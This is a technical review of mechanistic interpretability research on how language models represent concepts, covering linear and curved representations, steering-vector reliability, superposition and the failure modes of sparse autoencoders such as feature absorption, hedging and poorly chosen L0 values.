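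Models seem to represent numbers in a similar way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers used in two-digit addition as points on a helix. A simple helix fits in three dimensions, two for the turning and one for the steady climb. A linear probe for a number's size could do well by using only the climb and miss the turning. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described a curved representation for counting that, unlike a circle, has two ends. It too can lie in a flat subspace.

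Any curve fits into a flat subspace with enough dimensions, so the multi-dimensional hypothesis is informative only if the subspaces are small and their features don't interfere with each other.

The "onion" representation that Csordás and colleagues (2024) found in gated recurrent networks is a real exception to the idea that concepts are directions. These networks, an older architecture that reads a sequence one token at a time, encoded a token's position as distance from the centre of a set of concentric layers. In a simplified version, tokens in first position lie on a sphere of radius 1 and tokens in second position on a sphere of radius 3. Projecting the outer sphere onto any direction gives values from −3 to 3, which include every value the inner sphere can produce. Extra dimensions don't help, because both spheres fill the same ones. To tell the two positions apart, a researcher would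 have to measure the vector's length, which isn't a linear function of the vector.

The onion therefore refutes the strong form for neural networks in general, but it is weaker evidence about transformers. A transformer's rescaling step (layer normalisation) would erase any code that depended on the length of the whole activation, though a code that used length within a smaller subspace could survive.

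Finding a curve in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by moving activations gradually from one value of a concept to another, for instance from the average activation for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday". The probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the region matters to the output, but neighbouring days are a weak test of the curve. On the seven-day circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Wednesday to Thursday is 90% of the way from the centre to the circle, so steering along the line and along the curve should give similar results. Monday and Thursday would be a better test, because the straight line between them passes close to the centre, while the curve goes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

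### What sparse autoencoders do with a curve

An SAE can reconstruct the seven-day circle perfectly with three dictionary vectors 120 degrees apart, using a mixture of at most two latents for each day. (Two vectors are not enough, because the entries of a code can't be negative.) It can also do this with seven vectors, one for each day. If the dictionary vectors have length one and one of the three points at Monday, the L1 penalty averages about 1.64 per day with three latents and exactly 1 with seven. An SAE with spare latents will therefore get a lower loss by splitting the week into separate days than by representing it as one object.

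Michaud and colleagues saw this happen when they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a full circle, using an L1 penalty. As they increased the number of latents, the loss kept falling slowly and levelled off only after dozens of latents had spread around the circle, which they call tiling. Tiling could reduce the number of concepts an SAE learns, because a latent that covers another small part of a common curve isn't available for a rarer concept. In a simulation with one very common curved feature and many simple on-off features, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

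Michaud and colleagues use that number to illustrate how bad tiling could get, not to estimate what happens in real SAEs. It depends on the assumption that the loss for the curved feature falls very slowly as latents are added. When they let their toy data vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. Nobody knows the geometry of real features well enough to say which case is typical.

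Bhalla and colleagues looked at how SAEs divide up curves in practice. They use the term concept manifold for a curved set of activations that encodes one concept with several values, and distinguish three outcomes:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents covers the whole manifold.
- Shattering: different latents cover separate pieces of it.
- Dilution: many redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole.

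The first experiment used synthetic data for which the right answer was known. The data contained 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, helices and Möbius strips, embedded in 128 dimensions and added together a few at a time. TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capture when k was about 4. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when k was smaller, and larger values of k led to dilution.

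For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and the sparsity settings were 64, 128 and 256. They kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they selected the most useful latents one by one and measured how much of the shape the selected group could rebuild. This amount levelled off only when the group had many more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which is the sign of dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

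The SAEs preserved the geometry, since they reconstructed the activations fairly well. But a researcher who labels latents one at a time would find a latent for Tuesday and perhaps one for years ending in 7, and could easily miss that the model represents the days together as a week or the years together as a timeline.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble manifolds that had been split across latents by grouping latents that tend to activate together or to exclude each other. This recovered manifolds they already knew, for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping latents by the similarity of their dictionary vectors worked less well, although that comparison used only three latents from each of three manifolds. They regard the grouping as a workaround until there is a tool that looks for manifolds directly.

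### Why steering often fails

If a behaviour corresponds to one direction, adding that direction should push the model's answers the same way on every prompt. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. One dataset tests for short-sightedness by offering $10 now or $100 in a week. For each of 250 questions, they recorded the activation at layer 13 with the short-sighted answer filled in and again with the patient answer. They averaged the differences to get the steering vector, then added it while the model answered 500 new questions.

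The steering vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the questions, steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the other answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Braun's master's thesis, which extends these experiments, identifies two warning signs that a researcher can compute before steering at all. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences it averages. Suppose half of the differences are (1, 2) and half are (1, −2). The steering vector is (1, 0), but its cosine similarity with each difference is only 0.45, because most of what changes from one answer to the other cancels out in the average. The other warning sign is overlap along the steering direction. Braun projects the activations for both answers onto the line through their two averages and computes

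d′ = distance between the averages / typical spread around them

Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ were each associated with larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Vector length may explain some of the link with effect size, because the steerable datasets also had larger activation differences and Braun adds each vector at its natural length. Length alone wouldn't explain why fewer questions moved the wrong way.

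Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same pattern more widely, across 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. The correlation was still 0.74 when they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. All of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, so they don't establish how well the predictors work for free-form text.

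Steering may fail because the model doesn't represent the concept as a direction, or because the researcher has estimated the direction badly. Braun leans towards the first explanation, concluding that steering is unreliable when a straight direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. A synthetic experiment by Bhattarai and Alhanai suggests the second. They generated activations in which the target concept was a direction by construction, mixed in other features as noise, and computed steering vectors in the usual way. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the vector matched the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so a low ratio can mean that the direction exists but the researcher has estimated it badly.

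Two other explanations don't involve curved concepts either. A model may be biased towards answer "A" over answer "B". Or, if a model has more concepts than dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so steering along one also affects others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three concepts in a plane.

A result from Braun and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that each behaviour has a single direction. They computed steering vectors from seven styles of prompt, for instance with and without instructions or worked examples. The vectors performed about equally well, but the cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. This supports Barez and colleagues' caution about treating a direction that steers a behaviour as the model's only representation of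 it.

### When linear relations appear

Most of this evidence consists of examples for or against. Merullo and colleagues (2025) asked a more useful question, namely when linearity should be expected. As Lee and colleagues report, they studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as a country to its capital, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They tested whether one matrix W and one offset b could turn the model's mid-layer activation for any subject into its final-layer activation for the matching object:

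object = W · subject + b

This worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but failed for those whose subjects and objects seldom do, such as companies and their chief executives. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same contrast between these two relations, although the models had learned both well. A model can therefore learn a fact without retrieving it linearly.

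"Linear" has another meaning here, because W is a matrix that maps one set of activations to another, and a concept could be a direction even if no such matrix exists. The result is also a correlation, and Lee and colleagues list as an open question whether frequent co-occurrence causes linear representations. If it does, the assumption of linearity will be least reliable for concepts that rarely appear in training data, and experiments on capitals, sentiment or gender won't be evidence that it holds for them.

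## Do models store more concepts than they have dimensions?

If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a model with 4,096-dimensional activations could store at most 4,096 concepts. That seems far too few for a model that can discuss most of what people write about. Superposition would remove this limit but cause interference, meaning that a readout of one feature also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

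Researchers had already speculated about this when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed small networks learning to do it.

### A network that has to compress

Elhage and colleagues generated lists of numbers, each number standing for the strength of one feature. Every number was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A network had to compress each list x into a shorter vector h and then rebuild it:

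h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each direction, which gives one reading per feature. The term b is a learned bias. The loss gives errors on some features more weight than errors on others.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When the features were rarely zero, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rarely the features were active.

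Storing two features in opposite directions shows why rarity and the ReLU both matter. The network stores f₁ and f₂ in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This works unless both are active and cancel. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active 1% of the time, independently of the other. Dropping one feature gives an average squared error of 0.01. Sharing the dimension gets both features wrong once in 10,000 inputs, so the average squared error is 0.0002. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and find that sharing beats dropping a feature whenever each feature is active less than half the time.

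They also show that the best linear estimate of f₁ from h captures only half of its variance, however rare the features are. A researcher who used linear regression could therefore conclude that the network barely represents a feature that it stores almost perfectly. (A linear classifier that cuts at h = 0.5 would do much better, because applying a threshold is a nonlinear step.)

### Three features in a plane

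With three features and two dimensions, the most even arrangement is three vectors of length one, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two is −0.5. If the bias is zero and every active feature has strength 1, the readings are:

| Active features | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
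| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. With two equally strong features, the readout identifies both but halves their strength. If one is much weaker, the readout can miss it. For example, if the first has strength 1 and the second 0.4, the readout for the second is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU sets to zero. When all three are equally strong, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active.

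A better decoder could fix the errors with two active features, but not the failure with three. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors to represent red, green and blue. If a colour contains at most two of them, each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one colour, so a decoder could recover both strengths exactly. If a colour can contain all three, a dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, ⅔, ⅔) map to the same point, and no decoder can tell them apart.

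This kind of storage therefore depends on few features being active at once. In larger spaces, the interference from any one feature can be small, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A slightly negative bias then pushes small positive readings below zero, and the ReLU sets them to zero.

### Why SAEs need the hypothesis

Older methods for splitting up activations, such as principal component analysis, return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. There is little reason to train an SAE with a dictionary many times larger than that unless models store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

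The success of a large SAE is not evidence for superposition, however, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and training will fill at least part of it whether or not the model has that many features. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained were dead, meaning that they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The roughly 12 million live latents could still include many that overlap or divide up a single feature, as SAE latents do with the days of the week. Shi and colleagues report that the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, warn users that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

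### What mixed neurons show

The usual argument for superposition in real models starts from polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, such as both cats and cars. If a model has more features than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues think the best validation of their toy model is that it matches observations of these neurons. For instance, InceptionV1, an image classifier, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer.

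A neuron can respond to more than one feature even when the model has enough dimensions for all of them. If two features have perpendicular directions, one along each neuron's axis, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other.

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that neurons can also come to respond to several features in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can favour the same neuron for several features by chance, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep those features together even though other neurons are free. The way researchers identify such mixed neurons also has a problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the inputs that most strongly activate individual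 neurons and random directions, and found coherent patterns about as often for both.

Nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes to the mixed neurons in a trained language model. Neurons that respond to many things are therefore only weak evidence of superposition, though superposition may well be part of the explanation.

### More direct evidence

To test this directly, researchers would have to find the directions of more features than a layer has dimensions and show that a single decoder can read all of them. The toy networks pass this test because the experimenters chose the features. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of features, and the count depends on what is treated as a feature. A model that stores facts about 100,000 people might have a feature for each person, or it might represent them all by combining a few thousand features such as "novelist"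 and "nineteenth century". With 4,096 dimensions, it would need superposition for the first scheme but not necessarily for the second.

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found suggestive evidence of superposition in the early layers of the Pythia language models. Individual neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the sum of three neurons' activations distinguished it almost perfectly from the other word combinations observed. However, the researchers did not try to count more features than there were neurons, and the compound could itself be a combination of finer features.

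Concepts are easiest to count at the output layer, where each token has its own vector and the vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of dimensions, or width. Liu and colleagues (2025) treated these tokens as the features. If many directions are spread evenly through a space, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/width, and in their toy model the loss falls at the same rate. In open language models, they found that the loss fell in proportion to 1/width^0.91, close to the predicted 1/width. As Shi and colleagues point out, the match supports an interpretation of only the output layer. It doesn't establish that interference causes the loss, and Liu and colleagues did not measure the middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs.

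Low loss is also not enough to show that a network computes in superposition. A network with 50 neurons, trained to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features, did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. This suggested that its neurons were computing several functions at once. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the task mixed the features together in the target output, and when they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a similar network on the clean task. With squared error, it handled half of the features and ignored the rest, but when they raised the errors to the fourth power, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons. Small networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but a small change to the training objective can decide whether they do.

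### When interference helps

The features in the original experiments were mostly independent of each other, whereas concepts in text occur in groups. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the compression experiment with real word statistics. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out very common words such as prepositions. Each training example recorded which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, ignoring their order and how often each appeared. They trained a network with the same equations as the toy model on about 1.6 million of these "bags of words". The features are the words themselves, so they are known in advance and can be compared with what the network stores.

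Interference can help the network reconstruct a word, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. If interference were only noise, the network should reconstruct a word best when nothing else is active. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" on its own, but captured more than half of the word's variance in real text. In 81% of the test examples that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction.

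A made-up case shows how it can work. Suppose "Beatles" adds 0.2 to its own reading, each of four related words adds another 0.2, and the bias is −0.4. Then:

- "Beatles" alone reads 0.2 − 0.4, which the ReLU turns into 0.
- "Beatles" with all four related words reads 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.6.
- Two related words without "Beatles" read 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.
- All four related words without "Beatles" read 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, a false positive.

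The network uses overlap as evidence and still relies on the ReLU to filter out weak evidence. This is efficient, but it means that a high reading for "Beatles" partly reflects the presence of the word and partly a guess from its context. Anyone who treats the reading as a detector of the word alone will sometimes make systematic errors.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, makes such arrangements more likely. To filter out interference as noise, the network needs a direction of length about one for each word, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words. If it relies on correlations instead, they need only add up to the number of dimensions, which is smaller. In the experiments, a network with 200 dimensions grouped its word directions into clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but came back when Prieto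 and colleagues added weight decay.

The directions the network learned for the names of the months formed a circle. The text data has the same structure, since January appears with December and February more often than with August, and a principal component analysis of the data alone also arranges the twelve months in a ring. The ring is only the most prominent part of the learned arrangement. A linear decoder could recover which months were present with 98% of the variance explained, which requires more dimensions than a flat ring has.

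A circle can also appear for reasons unrelated to which words occur together. Networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, represent numbers as angles because angles are useful for the calculation. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in those experiments, so the data had no correlations for the networks to learn. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how the concepts occur together in the data, which is harder for a language model than for a bag of words. They have shown that constructive interference can produce clusters and circles similar to those in language models, but not that it caused those.

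### Overlap in a trained SAE

If overlap can be useful, the angle between two directions is a poor measure of how much they interfere. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure for pairs of SAE latents that also takes account of how the latents are used:

effective interference = overlap × how often both are active × average product of their strengths when both are active

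The overlap between two latents is the dot product of their dictionary vectors. Latents that are never active together have no effective interference, even if their overlap is 0.5. If two latents have an overlap of only 0.05 but are both active on 10% of tokens, and the product of their strengths averages 4 on those tokens, their effective interference is 0.02.

Researchers trained several types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, about 40 of them active at a time. In a restricted version, the encoder had to use the dictionary vectors as its weights. Overlap across the whole dictionary grew during training, while effective interference rose to a peak and then fell. Training made the vectors of latents that are often active together more nearly perpendicular, but not the vectors of other latents.

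Most SAEs have separate weights for the encoder. In these SAEs, latents that were often active together tended to keep overlapping dictionary vectors. The encoder's weights for one latent were nearly perpendicular to the dictionary vectors of the others, which prevented most of the confusion between them. The interactions were large, and their absolute values added up to roughly 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction.

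These numbers measure interference between the SAE's latents, and the model's own features may interact differently. For example, if an SAE splits one feature into several similar latents that are active together, they will show strong positive interference even though the model has only one feature there. A positive value also doesn't mean that the overlap improves the reconstruction. The measure is most useful as a warning against judging a dictionary only by the angles between its vectors, or trying to improve it by forcing every pair apart.

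### How many features fit

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear storage means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear readout means that a dot product with a probe vector recovers each feature's strength to within a small error ε. Linear storage doesn't guarantee linear readout, and the number of dimensions a model needs depends on which it has to satisfy.

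Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of dimensions. If the storage is linear but the decoder can be anything, a classical result from compressed sensing says that

d of order k log(m/k)

is enough to recover every combination exactly by minimising an L1 penalty. If one fixed linear map must do the reading, Garg and colleagues prove that

d of order k² log m

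is enough, and that d must be at least of order

(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

These bounds cover all combinations of at most k features with strengths between −1 and 1. The lower bound requires that ε is not too small, and the constants depend on ε.

If every pair of directions has an overlap below ε/k, k active features add at most k · ε/k = ε of interference to any reading. In d dimensions, m random directions have overlaps of at most about √(log m / d). Setting this equal to ε/k gives the sufficient number of dimensions, d = k² log m / ε².

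Adding features therefore requires few extra dimensions under either rule. Going from a million features to a billion raises k² log m by only half. Activating more features at once requires many more dimensions if the readout is linear. With a billion features, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies k log(m/k) by about 9 and k² log m by 100. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each probe doesn't help much. The encoder of a ReLU SAE has this form, so the k² log m rule applies to an SAE that is supposed to identify the active features in every possible combination.

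The proofs show that such an arrangement can exist, but training may not find it. They also cover only storing features, not computing with them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on networks that must be able to compute any member of certain families of simple logical functions. If the number of layers and the precision are fixed, the number of new features such a network can compute grows at most roughly with the square of its width, although it could store exponentially many.

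A model may not need a readout that works for every combination of features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied how many features can be active before a ReLU readout fails to pick out the right ones. In the worst case, the limit grows like √d, where d is the number of dimensions, even if the feature directions are spread very evenly. If features switch on at random, the readout is right with high probability up to a limit that grows like d/log m, where m is the number of features. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, √d is 64 and d/log m is about 300, although the actual limits also depend on constants. The higher limit assumes that all features are equally common and active independently of one another, which is not true of the words in WikiText.

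## Are only a few concepts active at a time?

A model can store more features than it has dimensions only if few of them are active at once, and an SAE is supposed to recover those few. Researchers call this sparsity, but they use the word to mean a claim about the world, a claim about the model, or a training penalty.

Hardly anyone disputes that most concepts are absent from most texts. It doesn't follow that only a few of a model's features are active on any one token, because the model may represent things that matter for every token, such as how long the current sentence is. Whether the number of active features is small also depends on what it is compared with. Two hundred active features are few compared with a million stored ones, but not compared with 2,000 dimensions.

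Researchers want latents that people can understand, but nobody knows how to write that into a loss function, so they use a sparsity penalty to limit the number of active latents instead. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) calls sparsity a proxy for interpretability and notes that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model's behaviour. So even if only a few concepts are active at a time, the penalty could still produce the wrong dictionary.

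### L1, L0 and TopK

An L1 penalty grows with the sum of a code's entries, and an L0 penalty grows with the number of nonzero entries. TopK uses no such penalty; it keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

These devices treat a feature differently even in the easiest case, where the dictionary vectors are perpendicular and have length one. If the feature has strength s and its latent has value z, an L1 penalty leads to the z that minimises

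(s − z)² + λz

which is z = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Every feature comes out too weak by the same amount. With an L0 penalty, keeping the feature costs λ and dropping it costs s², so the best code keeps the feature at full strength if s² > λ and otherwise drops it. With TopK, a feature survives if it is among the k strongest on that token, so its fate depends on what else is active. (A fixed k also causes trouble when concepts occupy different numbers of dimensions.)

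Because of the L0 rule, an SAE will tend to miss information that a model spreads over many directions, even if that information is important. With a penalty of λ = 0.05, the best code keeps a feature of strength 1 along one direction. If the same total variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, each has a strength of about 0.1, and the best code drops all of them because the squared strength, 0.01, is less than 0.05. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) studies a simplified model of this kind, with one stable direction and random variation spread over many others, and concludes that sparsity suppresses the spread-out part.

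### How a general latent acquires gaps

The word "short" starts with S. Suppose a model has one feature for "starts with S", with direction f₁, and one for the word "short", with direction f₂. Other S-words then produce the activation f₁, and "short" produces f₁ + f₂. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct both perfectly in two ways:

| Dictionary vectors | Active on other S-words | Active on "short" |
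|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | The f₁ latent | Both latents |
| f₁ and f₁ + f₂ | The f₁ latent | The f₁ + f₂ latent only |

The second dictionary uses one latent for "short" where the first uses two, so it has a lower penalty. But its "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", even though the word starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), because the specific latent has absorbed the direction of the general one.

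They prove that training pushes towards it. Let the "short" latent absorb a share δ of the general direction, so that its dictionary vector is f₂ + δf₁, while the general latent's value on "short" drops to 1 − δ. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1. If p is the frequency of "short" and q that of other S-words, the L1 penalty is proportional to

p(2 − δ) + q

which is lowest at δ = 1, full absorption. The proof lets the dictionary vectors vary in length. If they must have length one, the total on "short" still falls from 2 to about 1.41, so the incentive remains.

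Every δ reconstructs the data equally well, so minimizing reconstruction error does not favor the right dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

In a simulation with four perpendicular features, an L1 SAE recovered all of them when they were active independently. Absorption appeared when one specific feature could be active only together with a more general one, and a weaker form appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The usual assumptions about the model were true in these simulations, since all the features were directions and were rarely active. The L1 penalty caused the absorption, because it is lower for a code with fewer or weaker active latents, even if another code matches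 the features better.

The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent is active on most tokens that start with S (F1 of 0.81), but it is inactive on "short", where a latent for variants of that word is active instead. The dictionary vector of the "short" latent points only slightly along the direction that a linear probe finds for "starts with S". But the latent activates about five times as strongly as the general one usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for the right first letter. Removing it had little effect if Chanin and colleagues had already taken out the part of its vector along the probe's direction. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carries the information the model needs to spell the word.

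They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. First letters are unusually easy to test because anybody can check the right answer, and we don't know how common absorption is for concepts such as deception. A researcher who looked only at the text that most strongly activates the S latent would have no reason to suspect a gap.

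### Splitting and hedging

Feature splitting is related to absorption but less harmful. It occurs when one latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. For example, a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0 has one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A researcher can still find both and combine them. Latents that merge concepts are harder to correct for. If red things are often triangles, an SAE can use one fewer active latent by learning "red triangle", even though the model has separate features for "red" and "triangle".

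An SAE can also merge concepts because it has too few latents, a problem that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trace to the reconstruction error and not to the penalty. Suppose an SAE has one latent for two features, and the second feature is present on 20% of the inputs that contain the first and never otherwise. If the latent adds f₁ whenever the first feature is present, the average squared error on those inputs is 0.2. If it adds f₁ + 0.2f₂, the error is

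0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

The SAE does better by including a little of the second feature every time, although that amount is never exactly right. In the trained version of this example, the second feature's share of the latent was about a quarter of the first's.

If the two features tend to exclude each other, the latent picks up a negative amount of the second one. This happens because the SAE's constant vector contains some of every feature that has no latent of its own. When the first feature is present, the second is rarer than usual, so subtracting some of the second reduces the error.

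To look for hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the new concepts, their dictionary vectors should shift more along the new latents' vectors than along random ones. This happened at every SAE size they tried on Gemma 2 2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, but the shift was much larger in small SAEs.

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary therefore reduces hedging but worsens absorption. The Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside a large one and requires each of them to reconstruct the activation by itself. This keeps general latents from developing gaps, but the inner dictionaries hedge more because they are narrow. Giving them somewhat less weight in the loss improved several benchmark scores but eliminated neither problem.

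### What happens when L0 is wrong

Researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a matter of taste, trading fewer active latents against better reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, which is the number of features actually active in the model.

Their first simulation had five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so an average of two were active at once (a true L0 of 2). One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the features exactly. When the SAE's L0 was 1.8, the latents for the other four features all picked up some of the correlated feature, even though training started from the correct dictionary.

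In a larger simulation, with 50 correlated features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many features correctly, while at an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture. Mixtures improve reconstruction when only five latents can be active, because each latent can also include some of the concepts that usually accompany its own. The SAE with mixed latents had an average squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had 4.88 under the same limit, so a researcher who compared the two by sparsity and reconstruction would reject the correct one.

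Training can also correct an L0 that starts too high more easily than one that starts too low. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training still learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary vectors, reasoning that vectors that mix the same features overlap. In the simulations, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best at classifying text with a handful of latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they are too sparse on this measure.

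The overlap measure itself assumes that the model's feature directions are nearly perpendicular. In the main simulations, they were exactly perpendicular. If models learn overlapping directions for related concepts, as the network trained on Wikipedia words did, the correct dictionary would not have the lowest overlap. The classification results don't depend on this assumption, so they are better evidence that very low values of L0 are harmful. They are less useful for finding the exact L0 to use, and there may be no single correct value. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. The right number could also vary from token to token, for instance with the length of the preceding context.

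An L0 of 200 is small compared with 32,768 latents, but Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 dimensions. Ignoring constants, the limits Ivanitskiy and colleagues derived for a ReLU readout are 48 active features in the worst case and about 220 if features activate at random, so the model may have little capacity for more than 200.

### Why a larger budget can make latents less reliable

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that raising L0 to avoid mixing concepts can make the latents of TopK SAEs less sensitive. They measured sensitivity as the probability that a latent active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased.

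They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. Sensitivity barely depended on dictionary size. For rare latents, meaning those active on between 0.5% and 5% of the activations, it depended strongly on k:

| k | Average sensitivity of rare latents | Share of examples with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

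Reconstruction improved over the same range. The near-ties help explain the drop, because a larger k reaches further down the ranking, where scores are close together. In one case, a latent ranked 128th, just high enough to be kept, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's meaning. Training the SAE to keep such latents above their competitors raised rare-latent sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on held-out test texts. The same training helped only slightly on a Qwen model and not at all on Gemma 2 9B.

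Some of these losses may be harmless, since a latent for a particular wording should switch off when the wording changes. The measurement could also overstate the competition for k places in normal use. The SAEs learned to reconstruct single tokens, but Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before measuring sensitivity, and an average over dozens of tokens probably contains more features than any one of them.

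The result doesn't contradict the case for a higher L0, because sensitivity measures whether a latent is stable, not whether it is correct. A latent that mixes several related concepts might stay active under paraphrase more reliably than a precise one. Together, the two experiments make it doubtful that a single cutoff could be right for every latent.

### Latents that are active much of the time

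Even SAEs trained to be sparse have some latents that are active on 10–50% of tokens. Researchers have suspected that these dense latents are a fault of training, and some have tried to remove them with extra penalties. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that many of them reflect something real in the model.

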